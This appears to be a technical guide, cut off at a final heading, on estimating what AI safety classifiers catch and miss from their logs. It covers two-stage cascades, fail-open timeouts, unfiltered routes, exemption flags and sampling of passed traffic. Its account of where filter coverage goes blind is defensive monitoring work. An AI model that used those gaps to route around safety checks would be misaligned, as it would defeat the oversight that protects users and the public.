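# Measuring what AI content filters catch and miss from their logs

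## What a content filter does and what its log can show

A content filter is a classifier or rule, separate from the main AI model, that checks requests or responses against a written policy. Engineers also call it a guardrail or a safety classifier. AI companies run filters to keep their models from helping with weapons or cyberattacks. Other firms use them more broadly. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that the ride-hailing company Uber can set to also reject harmless requests unrelated to the job of the AI agent behind it.

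Each time a filter classifies an item as breaking the policy, the service logs the event, called a trigger, whether or not it then blocks anything. The log shows how often the filter fired and on what and, once people have reviewed the triggers, how often it was right to fire. It doesn't include the harmful requests that the filter missed.

### What the filter reads

An input filter checks the request before the main model starts to answer. An output filter checks the response, often piece by piece while the model is still writing. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used to run one of each for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The output filter had no access to the request, which made some harmful responses harder to catch because they look harmless without the question.

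*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's test of a single exchange classifier, a filter that reads both sides of the conversation. It checks the prompt first, then checks the response in batches, with the prompt as context. Anthropic compared it with the older pair of classifiers by red-teaming, which means paying people to try to get harmful output past the safeguards. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older pair and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, about half the rate. The exchange classifier used about 50% more computing power. The difference in rates is uncertain because two more discoveries against the exchange classifier would have erased nearly all of it.

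Some filters, called activation probes, are very small classifiers that work on the numbers the main model computes internally as it writes, rather than on text. Anthropic and OpenAI each use one. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company has to train and tune these classifiers separately for each model because the internal patterns differ.

Content the user didn't type can trigger a filter. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the checks also cover memory, files and web search results. A service may also run several filters at once, each for one kind of harm, as Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes. If two of them fire on one request, an analyst reading the log has to decide whether to count one trigger or two.

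### Scores and thresholds

Most classifiers produce a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which an item counts as a trigger. A lower threshold catches more violating items but also more harmless ones. In Uber's simpler filter, a language model outputs a single token, allow or block.

One way to pick the threshold is to choose a tolerable trigger rate on some reference traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set both systems just described to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. On Anthropic's production traffic, the older pair then refused 0.073% of queries and the exchange classifier refused 0.038%. A trigger rate depends on both the filter and the traffic, so a rate measured on one stream of traffic is not a reliable guide to the rate on another.

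The policy behind a filter matters as much as its threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it gave the model a very broad biology filter that deliberately covered some requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin. In August it rewrote the filter's rules and retrained it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that biology-related triggers fell by about 85% in testing. An analyst couldn't tell from the log alone whether the filter had become more precise or had started to miss harmful requests, because both would produce the same drop. Anthropic believes the filter became more precise because it separately checked that the new version would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research content.

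### What happens after a trigger

The simplest action is to block the request or cut off the response. A service can also hand the request to another model. On the Fable models, biology triggers currently send the request to Claude Opus 5, and offensive cybersecurity triggers send it to Opus 4.8. Both are less capable than the Fable models. Attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning are blocked outright. OpenAI sometimes pauses the response while a second check runs, then resumes it if the check finds nothing harmful. Milder actions include adding instructions that steer the model's answer, which Anthropic can do, and letting the item through but flagging it for later review by people or software.

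The filter's action affects what the log looks like. *Fallbacks*, a documentation page for Inspect, the testing tool from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), says that when Claude's filters refuse a request, the interface can return a normal response with a special stop reason instead of an error. Counting only error codes would miss these refusals.

Handing a conversation over to another model also complicates the counting, because one violating request can trigger the filter several times. In Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays with the Opus model after a switch. If the user switches back, the original request may still be part of the conversation and may set off the filter again.

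For the same reason, a rate should come with its unit. Anthropic said in its launch post for Fable 5 that the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions. If each session held 20 requests and each affected session had one trigger, 5% of sessions would be 0.25% of requests. Both figures would describe the same triggers, so the per-session figure is not comparable with the per-query rates above.

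### Two-stage filters

Running a strong classifier over all traffic takes a lot of compute, so many services run a lighter classifier first and pass only suspicious items to the stronger one. Frequent false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because a flag there leads to a second check, not a refusal.

Cunningham and colleagues describe Anthropic's January 2026 design, in which an activation probe first scores every exchange. If the score crosses a threshold, a second classifier scores the exchange too, and a weighted combination of the two scores determines whether the system flags it. The company ran the system in shadow mode for a month from December 1, 2025, scoring live traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%.

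At these rates, 55,000 of every million queries reach the second stage, and 500 end as triggers. The 945,000 that don't reach the second stage don't appear in its log. If the probe gives a violating exchange a low score, the stronger classifier can't correct the mistake because it never runs on that exchange.

The share of violating items that the whole system catches equals the share that the first stage escalates times the share of those that the second stage catches. If the first stage escalates 80% of violating items and the second catches 95% of those, the system catches 76%. A team that reviewed only escalated items would measure 95% and could mistake it for the whole system's catch rate.

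For an earlier version of the cascade, Cunningham and colleagues chose a first-stage threshold that flagged the vast majority of examples from internal red-teaming. This is useful evidence about the first-stage share for known attacks, but it doesn't show how well the first stage catches violating requests from ordinary users.

OpenAI's filter has two tiers. The first is a fast classifier that checks only whether a message concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. The second, a model trained to reason about the safety policy, classifies the response and blocks it if it falls into a forbidden class. A first-tier flag is therefore no sign of wrongdoing, and a count of these flags mostly measures how much people talk about those subjects.

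Escalating more items generally lowers the miss rate and gives the second stage more work, but the size of the gain varies. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) tests a small first-stage model with a large second stage on PolyGuard, a set of labelled prompts and responses. Escalating 62% of prompts instead of 43% raised the detection score for unsafe prompts, which penalises both misses and false alarms, from 77.4 to 81.1. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) compares two escalation settings in a similar pipeline, and the same kind of score barely changed on four of five datasets. The operator therefore has to measure the gain on its own traffic.

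### The four outcomes

A violating item is a request, response or conversation that breaks the written policy, as determined by careful review rather than by the filter. Every item the filter examined then falls into one of four cells.

| | Violating | Not violating |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered | Caught (*a*) | False alarm (*b*) |
| Did not trigger | Miss (*c*) | Correctly passed (*d*) |

All the basic measures are ratios of these cells. Recall is the share of violating items that trigger the filter, and the miss rate is one minus recall. Precision is the share of triggers that fall on violating items. Prevalence is the share of all traffic that is violating. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-violating items that trigger the filter.

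In an invented month, a service receives 1,000,000 requests. Its filter examines all of them, and 5,000 trigger it. Reviewers check every trigger and find that 3,600 are violating, so *a* is 3,600 and *b* is 1,400. Nobody knows how the remaining 995,000 requests divide between *c* and *d*. Two possibilities are that the month had 4,000 violating requests in total or that it had 12,000.

| Measure | Formula | 4,000 violating | 12,000 violating |
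|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger rate | (*a* + *b*) / all | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Precision | *a* / (*a* + *b*) | 72% | 72% |
| Misses | *c* | 400 | 8,400 |
| Prevalence | (*a* + *c*) / all | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| Recall | *a* / (*a* + *c*) | 90% | 30% |
| False-alarm rate | *b* / (*b* + *d*) | 0.141% | 0.142% |

The trigger log is identical in both months, even though the filter catches nine in ten violating requests in one month and only three in ten in the other.

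The reviewed log shows that there were at least 3,600 violating requests, so prevalence was at least 0.36%, but it sets no useful limit on recall. Telling the two months apart requires evidence, such as a reviewed random sample, about the 995,000 requests that did not trigger the filter. About one in 2,500 of these is violating in the first month and about one in 120 in the second.

Precision is easy to confuse with the false-alarm rate. In the invented month, 28% of triggers are false alarms, so precision is 72%, but only 0.14% of harmless requests trigger the filter. The false-alarm rate is so low because harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones. For the same reason, precision on a test set can overstate a filter's precision on real traffic. On Uber's benchmark, where about half of the messages should be blocked, the best version of the company's filter had a recall of 95.3%, a false-alarm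 rate of 3.6% and a precision of 96.3%. If recall and the false-alarm rate stayed the same but only 1% of traffic were violating, precision would fall to about 21%.

### Why the trigger rate does not reveal recall

The identity behind the invented month is short. Triggers come from violating items that the filter catches and from harmless items that it flags by mistake, so:

trigger rate = recall × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence)

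This gives 0.9 × 0.4% + 0.141% × 99.6% = 0.5% in the first month and 0.3 × 1.2% + 0.142% × 98.8% = 0.5% in the second. The log supplies only the left-hand side of the equation. Because the right-hand side has three unknowns, an increase in one can offset a fall in another and leave the total unchanged.

Epidemiologists have known the problem for decades, because a medical test also sorts people imperfectly into positive and negative. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave the correction. In the terms used here it reads:

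prevalence = (trigger rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

The correction needs recall as an input. For the invented month, assuming a recall of 90% gives a prevalence of 0.4%, while assuming 30% gives 1.2%. Someone must therefore first measure the filter's error rates on items whose true status is known.

Even then the estimate may be imprecise. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, work through a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. Correcting for the test's known errors lowers the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. Most of that uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, which an earlier study had measured on only 32 women without HIV. The problem is worse for filters, since violating traffic is usually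 rarer than HIV was in this survey. The formula can also return a negative prevalence when the false-alarm rate from a test set exceeds the trigger rate in production, which is a sign that the test set does not resemble the traffic.

Published figures can cause the same confusion. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's summary of its January 2026 design, gives the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries". The underlying paper defines it as the share of all queries refused, which is a trigger rate. If violating queries are rare, the false-alarm rate cannot be much above 0.05%. But readers cannot tell from this figure how many of the 500 triggers per million queries were catches and how many were mistakes.

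A filter that triggers more often is not necessarily stronger. Anthropic's older pair of classifiers refused almost twice as large a share of production queries as the exchange classifier did, yet testers found vulnerabilities in the older pair at about twice the rate. The comparison is loose because the two systems guarded different models.

Pal and colleagues, engineers at Uber, wrote in October 2026 that allow and block rates "are not themselves estimates of false-positive or false-negative rates". For every interaction, their system logs the decision, the agent, the boundary it checked (request or response), the policy version, the delay and the final outcome, but not whether the decision was correct. They treat allow and block rates as a way to find examples worth investigating, and say that error rates require examples with known labels or samples that someone has judged independently.

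### Three things called coverage

People who write about filters use the word "coverage" for at least three quantities.

Traffic coverage is the share of all traffic that the filter examined. OpenAI uses "coverage" in roughly this sense in saying that its monitor for misbehaving agents does not run on one of its APIs. Coverage is also incomplete at Uber, whose filter rejects 2.1% of prompts for being too long before the model has judged them. In a month of a million prompts, that would be 21,000 rejections with no verdict on policy. If an analyst counted them as triggers, they would far outnumber the real ones.

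Policy coverage is the set of harms that the filters address. Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5 uses "coverage" in this sense and lists cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on a model's answers to copy its abilities). A filter can examine every request and still be unable to detect fraud if it wasn't built to address fraud.

The third use of "coverage" is for the share of violating items caught, which is better called recall. High coverage in one sense doesn't guarantee high coverage in the others. Suppose a filter examines 80% of traffic and catches 90% of the violating items there. It catches 72% of all violating items if violations are equally common in the unexamined traffic, and fewer if people intent on misuse have found the interface where no filter runs. The trigger log doesn't show this gap, because a filter that someone has switched off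 records nothing, just like a working filter on a day without violations.

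## Checking that the filter ran and that the log is complete

When a log shows no triggers for an hour, the traffic may have been harmless, the filter may have missed violations, or the filter may not have been running. Analysts should rule out the last explanation before estimating anything else, because when they estimate misses, they usually treat a request without a trigger as one that the filter examined and passed. This check is mostly counting and doesn't require reading any conversations.

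### The fields a record needs

The service needs a record for every item that should have reached the filter, not only those that triggered it. This includes items that passed and items on which the filter failed.

| Field | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Request identifier | Matching a verdict to its request and removing duplicates |
| Session identifier | Counting repeated triggers in one conversation once |
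| Time | Comparing the log with outages, releases and changes of settings |
| Product route | Separate counts for each app, API or other path to the model |
| Filter version | Telling a change in the filter from a change in the traffic |
| Threshold and raw score | Finding items that nearly triggered, and working out what another threshold would have done |
| Verdict | Counting what the filter judged to be violating |
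| Action taken | Counting what the service blocked, rerouted or let through |
| Error or timeout | Telling "checked and passed" from "never checked" |

A version label is useful only if the rules behind it stay fixed. When Uber's engineers deploy a policy, they copy its lists of allowed and blocked topics into a snapshot that later edits don't change, as Pal and colleagues describe. An analyst can then recover the rules behind an old decision. The date alone wouldn't identify them, because Uber tests a new policy on part of its traffic while the old one is still running. In the shadow stage of such a test, Uber runs both policies on the same request, but only the old policy's decision affects the user. The record should show which decision took effect, or the analyst will count blocks that never happened.

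Uber's filter outputs only "allow" or "block", so it has no score in the usual sense. An operator of such a filter could instead record the probability the model assigned to "block".

### Failing open and failing closed

Filters crash, time out and lose their network connections. A service fails open if it lets a request through when the filter returns no verdict, and fails closed if it blocks the request. Failing open keeps the product working but lets some unchecked requests through, which failing closed prevents at the expense of turning away harmless users.

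A filter failure can look very different in the log depending on whether the service fails open (lets unchecked requests through) or fails closed (blocks them), and on how it records them. Suppose a service gets 100,000 requests a day, 0.5% of them trigger the filter, and 72% of the triggers are correct. One day the filter fails on 2,000 requests at random, and the other 98,000 produce about 490 triggers. If the service fails open and records the failures as passes, the trigger rate falls from 0.5% to 0.49%, which is too small a change to notice. If it fails closed and records the failures as triggers, the rate rises to 2.49%, and precision appears to fall to roughly 15% although the filter's accuracy hasn't changed. Recording the failures under a separate value, "not checked", avoids both errors.

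Sample code in Matsuzaki's *Securing AI agents*, published for the monitoring company Datadog, shows how easily a failed check can be mistaken for a clean result. The code sends text to a filter service run by Amazon. In its normal mode, the code fails closed, so after an error it withholds the text and returns a message that the check failed. Its detection-only mode reports what the filter found without changing the text. After an error in that mode, the code returns the original text and reports that the filter detected nothing, as it does for harmless text. An operator who used detection-only mode to measure the filter before turning on blocking would count every failed check as a clean result. If the filter's identifier is missing from the settings, the code skips the check in both modes and raises no error.

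Failures also tend to cluster at busy times. Pal and colleagues timed Uber's filter on a single processor and found that the slowest 1% of checks took at least 77 milliseconds at 5 requests per second and at least 104 milliseconds at 50. With a 100-millisecond timeout, more than 1% of checks would time out at 50 requests per second, and fewer would at 5. An application that failed open would then leave the largest share of its traffic unchecked when it was busiest.

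A partial outage is harder to spot than a complete one. Cloudflare's status notice *Issues with AI Security for Apps* (2026) describes a partial outage in the product it uses to screen requests to its customers' AI applications. At 16:31 UTC on October 27, Cloudflare announced that it was investigating "intermittent failures in unsafe topic detection". Three minutes later, it had identified the problem and was working on a fix. Cloudflare didn't say in either update whether the product had blocked the unchecked requests or let them through, so customers would have had to find out from their own records. Because the failures were intermittent, a customer's filter might have triggered less often without stopping completely, in which case an alert set for zero triggers would not have gone off. The official start time is the time of the first update, so the failures may have begun earlier.

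### Matching requests with verdicts

For each product route, the main check compares the list of requests the service answered with the list of requests for which the filter recorded a verdict. The first list has to come from a source other than the filter, such as billing records or the logs of the servers that run the main model. If it comes from the filter's own software, requests on a route that bypasses the filter will be missing from both lists, and the lists will still match.

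Some services need several checks per request. Matsuzaki describes four points at which an AI agent can call a filter: before the model first reads the prompt, before a tool call, after the tool returns its result, and before the final answer. In Matsuzaki's demonstration, one request led to two tool calls and therefore six checks. A service built this way should run two checks per completed request plus two per tool call, or fewer if a check blocks the request partway. Each point needs its own count, because a broken check on tool results could otherwise go unnoticed among thousands of working checks on prompts.

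In an invented example with one check per request, a service that fails open answers 1,000,000 requests in a day.

| Route | Requests answered | With a verdict | Error or timeout | No record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | 600,000 | 597,000 | 3,000 | 0 |
| API | 300,000 | 291,000 | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| Batch jobs | 80,000 | 0 | 0 | 80,000 |
| Partner site | 20,000 | 12,000 | 0 | 8,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 900,000 | 9,000 | 91,000 |

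The API's verdict log has 300,000 rows, as many as there were answered requests. But 9,000 of the rows are duplicates, which the filter wrote when the software retried a check, so 9,000 answered requests have no verdict in the log. Because the totals match, the analyst can find this gap only by matching the two lists by request identifier.

For the 3,000 API requests with no record, either the filter didn't run or the logging system lost the result. A running total kept by the filter can show which happened. If the filter counted 3,000 more checks than the log contains, the checks probably took place and the records were lost afterwards. The batch route has no records because its engineers never connected it to the filter.

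Traffic coverage that day was 90%. Suppose careful review shows that the filter catches 90% of the violating items in the traffic it examined. Recall over all traffic also depends on how common violations are in the rest:

overall recall = *R*(1 − *u*) / (1 − *u* + *ku*)

Here *R* is recall on examined traffic, *u* is the unexamined share of traffic, and *k* is the violation rate in unexamined traffic divided by the rate in examined traffic. Overall recall is 81% if the two rates are equal, 62% if the unexamined rate is four times as high, and 43% if it is ten times as high.

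Reviewers can't determine *k* from the 900,000 examined requests, even if they review all of them. To estimate it, they have to review a sample of the other 100,000, or run the filter on those requests late and correct for its errors. Both methods are possible only if the service kept those requests.

### Exemption flags

An exemption flag is a setting that lets some traffic skip the filter. Operators create these flags, for example, to let staff test the model or an approved customer do sensitive work. The analyst should list every flag with its owner, purpose, expiry date and the amount of traffic it exempted.

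The list should also show what each flag turns off. If a flag stops only the blocking, the filter still scores the traffic and the measurements remain complete. If it also stops the logging, the log omits that traffic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a flag intended for internal use turned off both blocking and logging on contractor traffic at Anthropic, and that the traffic could be searched later only because the transcripts had been stored.

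Some exemptions are accidents, such as the missing identifier in Matsuzaki's code and the unconnected batch route, and no official list will include them. An engineer can find some of them by searching the code for every condition under which a request skips the filter. The matching exercise reveals others, because it leaves requests without a record that no known flag explains. In the invented day, a flag for one customer explains the partner site's 8,000 requests without a record, but the batch route's 80,000 would have had no explanation until someone traced the route. The analyst should keep looking as long as any requests without a record remain unexplained.

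### Test inputs and alerts

Matching usually finds a gap hours or days after it starts. An operator can find large gaps sooner by sending two test inputs down each route at regular intervals, one that should trigger the filter and one that shouldn't. The input that should trigger the filter can be one it has always caught, since the test is meant to check whether the filter is running, not how well it performs.

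Tests should use an ordinary account and the same interface as customers. A staff account may carry an exemption flag, in which case the tests would not show what customers experience. Analysts then need to use the tests' request identifiers to remove them from the trigger counts.

A test every five minutes would detect a complete failure within about five minutes, but it is less reliable for partial failures. If one check in five fails at random, the chance that all 12 tests in an hour work normally is 0.8¹², or about 7%. If only one check in fifty fails, that chance is 78%, so an hour of tests would probably miss the problem. Matching requests with verdicts makes such small gaps easier to find.

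Operators commonly set alerts for high trigger rates. A filter that has stopped produces no triggers, so they also need alerts for missing records. The most useful figure is the number of verdicts per request on each route, which should stay close to its expected value at every hour.

The trigger count is a weaker signal, especially for filters that rarely fire. A filter with 5,000 triggers a month averages about seven an hour. If triggers arrived independently and at a steady rate, an hour without any would occur by chance about once in six weeks, so it would be worth checking. Under the same assumptions, a filter for a rarer harm that averages two triggers a day would have a day without any about once a week, so an alert for such days would go off too often to be useful.

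### Keeping traffic that did not trigger

The fields above can show that a filter ran, but finding out what it missed usually requires the content of requests that passed. To review these requests by sampling, the service has to keep a random selection of them and record each request's chance of being selected. In the previous section's invented month, 995,000 requests did not trigger the filter. A 1% sample would contain 9,950 of them, including about 4 misses if the month had 4,000 violating requests and about 84 if it had 12,000. A service that expects few misses therefore needs a larger sample to find a useful number of them.

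Replay means running stored traffic through a filter again. For this, the service has to store everything the filter received, which may include earlier messages, files and search results as well as the user's last message. An analyst can test whether the stored copy is complete by replaying some items through the same filter version that first checked them. If the new scores differ noticeably from the logged ones, part of the stored copy is probably missing or altered.

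Privacy commitments limit these checks. According to Pal and colleagues, Uber keeps raw prompts and responses out of its routine metrics. When it retains content for debugging or for improving the filter, it takes only a sample, minimises or redacts the text, restricts access and deletes it after a fixed period. These protections are sensible, but redaction can remove the words that affected the filter's score, which makes replay less faithful.

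Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the provider doesn't keep their requests or responses after replying. Reviewers can't sample this traffic later and engineers can't replay it, so estimating the filter's errors on it requires methods that don't require reading the inputs. If these customers send a quarter of all requests, a miss rate measured on stored traffic covers only the other three quarters. Applying that rate to the whole service would be risky, because these customers probably use the model differently from everyone else.

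Deletion periods limit how far back an analyst can look. If a service deletes ordinary conversations after 30 days and discovers a gap that has lasted 90 days, it can search only the last 30 days of it. Many users also delete conversations themselves, and those who have misused the service have more reason to. The surviving conversations may therefore contain a smaller share of violations than the original traffic.

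If a service keeps triggered content longer than other content, reviewers cannot look for misses once the service deletes everything that passed, though they can still measure precision for that period. The best remedy is to draw the sample early and have reviewers label it before the deletion date. The service can then delete the text and keep the labels, scores and filter versions, if its privacy commitments allow. This preserves the estimate for the old filter, but nobody can run the deleted items through a new one.

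### Logging duties in EU law

According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the European Union's AI Act will require AI systems that it classifies as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks, monitoring the systems once they are on the market and overseeing their operation.

The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. These systems must at least log the start and end of each use, the database, the inputs that led to a match and the people who verified the results. The list doesn't include inputs that led to no match, so an operator could meet this minimum and still be unable to find the matches its system missed, as with a log of triggers.

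Organisations that use a high-risk AI system must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Article 19 of the EU AI Act sets the same minimum for the companies that provide the system. Other laws, particularly those on data protection, can change either period.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July and set new starting dates. The duties will apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification. They will apply from August 2, 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of the product laws listed in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then will come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply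 by August 2, 2030 even if it doesn't. A chatbot doesn't become high-risk merely by having a content filter, and none of the three articles mentions such filters.

From December 2, 2026, another part of the amended Act bars providers from offering an AI system that can foreseeably and reproducibly generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, unless it has reasonable and adequate safeguards. Under the amending regulation's preamble, these safeguards can include prompt guardrails and content filters, and they are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output. A provider that relied on a filter but had no record of it running would have trouble demonstrating that it worked, although the prohibition does not itself require logging.

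## Estimating misses by sampling traffic that did not trigger the filter

If the log records every request the filter examined, the misses are among the requests it passed. To estimate their number, people have to read a random sample of those requests and judge each one against the policy. The main difficulty is that most of the requests are harmless, so reviewers rarely find a miss.

### Verification bias

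Reviewing the requests that triggered a filter lets a team measure the filter's precision but not its recall. None of these requests is a miss, so recall calculated from them would be 100% however poor the filter was. It still makes sense for a service to review triggers first, because a trigger may call for action against an account, and a few hundred triggers contain far more violations than a few hundred ordinary requests.

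Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Doctors give the definitive test, such as a biopsy, mostly to patients whose screening test was positive, so nobody learns how many of the others are ill. The review *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that the share of positives who are ill, the medical equivalent of precision, stays unbiased as long as only the screening result determines who gets the definitive test. If other information about the patient also affects who gets it, that share becomes unreliable too. A filter's measured precision would become unreliable in the same way if reviewers were more likely to check triggers from accounts that other users had complained about.

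According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, a review of 112 studies in major medical journals found the bias in 54% of them.

Verification bias can also be large. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) shows this with an invented cancer screening programme. Of 500 patients, 100 have an abnormal scan, and 75 of those have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 patients with a normal scan, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%.

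*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes the standard correction, which Begg and Greenes published in 1983. It uses the proportions of verified patients who are ill to estimate how many unverified patients are ill. In the example, 50 cancers in 75 biopsies imply about 67 among the 100 abnormal scans, and 5 in 40 imply about 50 among the 400 normal ones. The scan therefore caught about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

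The correction assumes that nothing except the test result influenced who had the biopsy. That is hard to guarantee in medicine, where doctors and patients decide whether to do one, but a filter's operator can guarantee it by choosing at random which requests to review.

### Drawing and labelling the sample

The analyst first decides which version of the policy to apply and what the unit of review will be. All reviewers should use the same written version, normally the one in force when the filter ran. If they judge traffic from June by stricter rules adopted in August, they will count some requests as misses even though the filter was right to pass them.

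The sampling unit can be a request, an exchange or a whole conversation, but it has to match the unit in the log. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge model (a language model that labels items before or in place of a human reviewer) that checked AI agents handling transactions. The paper measured the judge's recall by counting patterns of failure, but used it to correct a rate per turn of conversation. Because of this mismatch, it presents the corrected figures as an order-of-magnitude illustration, not a measurement.

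Blocking makes the choice of unit harder because a blocked request has no response. Reviewers who see whole exchanges can tell which ones the filter stopped, and they have less information for judging them. Showing only the request solves this if the policy covers requests by themselves.

The analyst then divides the examined traffic into three groups and draws a random sample from each (stratified sampling). The first group contains the requests that triggered the filter. The second contains those that scored just below the threshold, which are grouped separately because violations are usually much more common there than in the rest of the passed traffic. The third and largest group contains the remaining requests. In a two-stage filter, requests that the first stage escalated and the second stage passed can serve as the near-threshold group.

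The analyst has to set the boundary between the groups before anyone sees a label. Violations found through complaints or news reports help explain how the filter fails, but they don't belong in the sample because their chance of selection is unknown.

Reviewers should label the requests without seeing the filter's verdict or score, because a reviewer who knows that the filter passed a request may expect it to be harmless and read it less carefully. The simplest way to do this is to shuffle the samples into one queue.

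Every request also needs the same depth of review. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots in which only 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the definitive test. For the other 74, the researchers checked only whether signs of a clot appeared later. Using a better check for positive results than for negative ones makes a test look more accurate than it is. An operator would make the same mistake by sending requests that triggered the filter to specialists and giving those that passed a quick look.

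### The invented month with a sample

In the hypothetical month, the filter flagged 5,000 of 1,000,000 requests, and the log was equally consistent with 400 misses and 8,400. Suppose reviewers read 500 of the flagged requests and 3,000 of those that passed.

| Group | Requests | Reviewed | Found violating | Weight | Estimated violating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered | 5,000 | 500 | 360 | 10 | 3,600 |
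| Near threshold | 20,000 | 1,000 | 40 | 20 | 800 |
| Low score | 975,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 487.5 | 0 |

The weight is one divided by the chance of selection, or the number of requests that each reviewed request represents. Multiplying the finds by the weights gives the last column, and recall follows:

recall = 3,600 / (3,600 + 800 + 0) = 82%

Without the weights, the analyst would count 360 catches and 40 misses and report a 90% catch rate. That figure is too high because reviewers read one trigger in 10 but only one near-threshold request in 20.

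The sample rules out both earlier possibilities. Reviewers found 40 misses near the threshold, but they would have found at most about 20 if there had been only 400 misses overall. They found no violating requests in the low-score sample, where they would have found about 15 if there had been 8,400 misses.

Grouping the requests by score improved the lower end of the estimate much more than the upper end. A plain random sample of 3,000 passed requests would have included only about 60 from near the threshold, and two or three misses in all. If it had found two, the 95% confidence interval for total misses would run from about 80 to 2,400. The grouped sample shows there were at least several hundred misses, but the highest plausible number is still well over 2,000 because it depends on the low-score group.

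### What zero finds can show

Finding no violations in 2,000 low-score requests doesn't mean there are none among 975,000. Surgeons face the same problem when a complication hasn't yet occurred in any of their patients. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend the rule of three in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. If an event has occurred in none of *n* cases, and *n* is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*.

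The rule follows from a calculation. If a share *p* of requests are violations, a random sample of *n* requests contains none with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so if the share were higher, the sample would very probably have contained at least one violation.

For the low-score group, the limit is 3/2,000, or 0.15%, which is about 1,460 requests. Recall would then be 3,600 / (3,600 + 800 + 1,460), or 61%.

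Statistics software may give a higher limit. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains that a standard 95% interval leaves a 2.5% chance of error on each side. When the sample contains no misses, the interval can't err on the lower side, so the upper limit has 97.5% confidence. That limit is about 3.7/*n*, or 1,800 requests here. The analyst should say which limit a report uses.

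The next table varies the estimate for one group at a time, keeping the other two at their point estimates. The first two ranges are ordinary 95% intervals, and the third uses the rule of three.

| Group | Plausible number violating | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered | 3,400 to 3,800 | 81% to 83% |
| Near threshold | 590 to 1,080 | 86% to 77% |
| Low score | 0 to 1,460 | 82% to 61% |

The low-score group dominates because each label there represents almost 50 times as many requests as a label on a request that triggered the filter. Another 1,000 labels near the threshold would not change the 61%, but the same number in the low-score group would raise it to 67% if they again revealed no misses.

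Taking the worst end of all three ranges gives a recall of 57%, but this is too pessimistic, since all three samples are very unlikely to have been off by that much in the same direction. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several rule-of-three limits compounds their pessimism. An analyst who split the low-score group into ten equal parts, with 200 clean labels in each, would get a limit of about 1,460 misses for each part and 14,600 in total. Pooling the same 2,000 labels gives a limit of about 1,460 for the whole group.

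A single find can also change the estimates substantially. One violating request in the low-score sample would have added 488 to the estimated misses and cut estimated recall from 82% to 74%. Cronin and Vickers found the same problem in published medical research. A study of a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer found no missed cases and reported a corrected sensitivity (the medical term for recall) of 100%. One missed case would have lowered that figure to 70%. A study of heart scans found 32 missed cases and had a corrected sensitivity of 65%. Finding 25 or 40 missed cases instead would have changed that figure only to 68% or 62%. The near-threshold sample, with 40 finds, is about as stable as the heart study.

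Analysts often compute an interval for recall by bootstrapping, which means drawing thousands of new samples from the reviewed items, with replacement, and seeing how much the result varies. If one account sends many similar requests, they should redraw whole accounts, because 50 near-copies hold much less information than 50 unrelated requests. But if all 2,000 requests reviewed from the low-score group are harmless, every redraw from them will be harmless too, so the bootstrap leaves out that group's uncertainty. Cronin and Vickers simulated screening studies in which a tenth of the participants had the definitive test, and found that 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time.

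To get an upper limit of 100 on misses in the low-score group, which would put recall at 80% or more, a reviewer would have to label 3 × 975,000 / 100 requests, or about 29,000, and find all of them harmless. At a minute each, this would take one person 12 weeks of full-time work. If the group actually contained 30 misses, the sample would have about a 59% chance of including at least one, and finding just one would raise the limit from 100 to about 160.

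### Judge models as labellers

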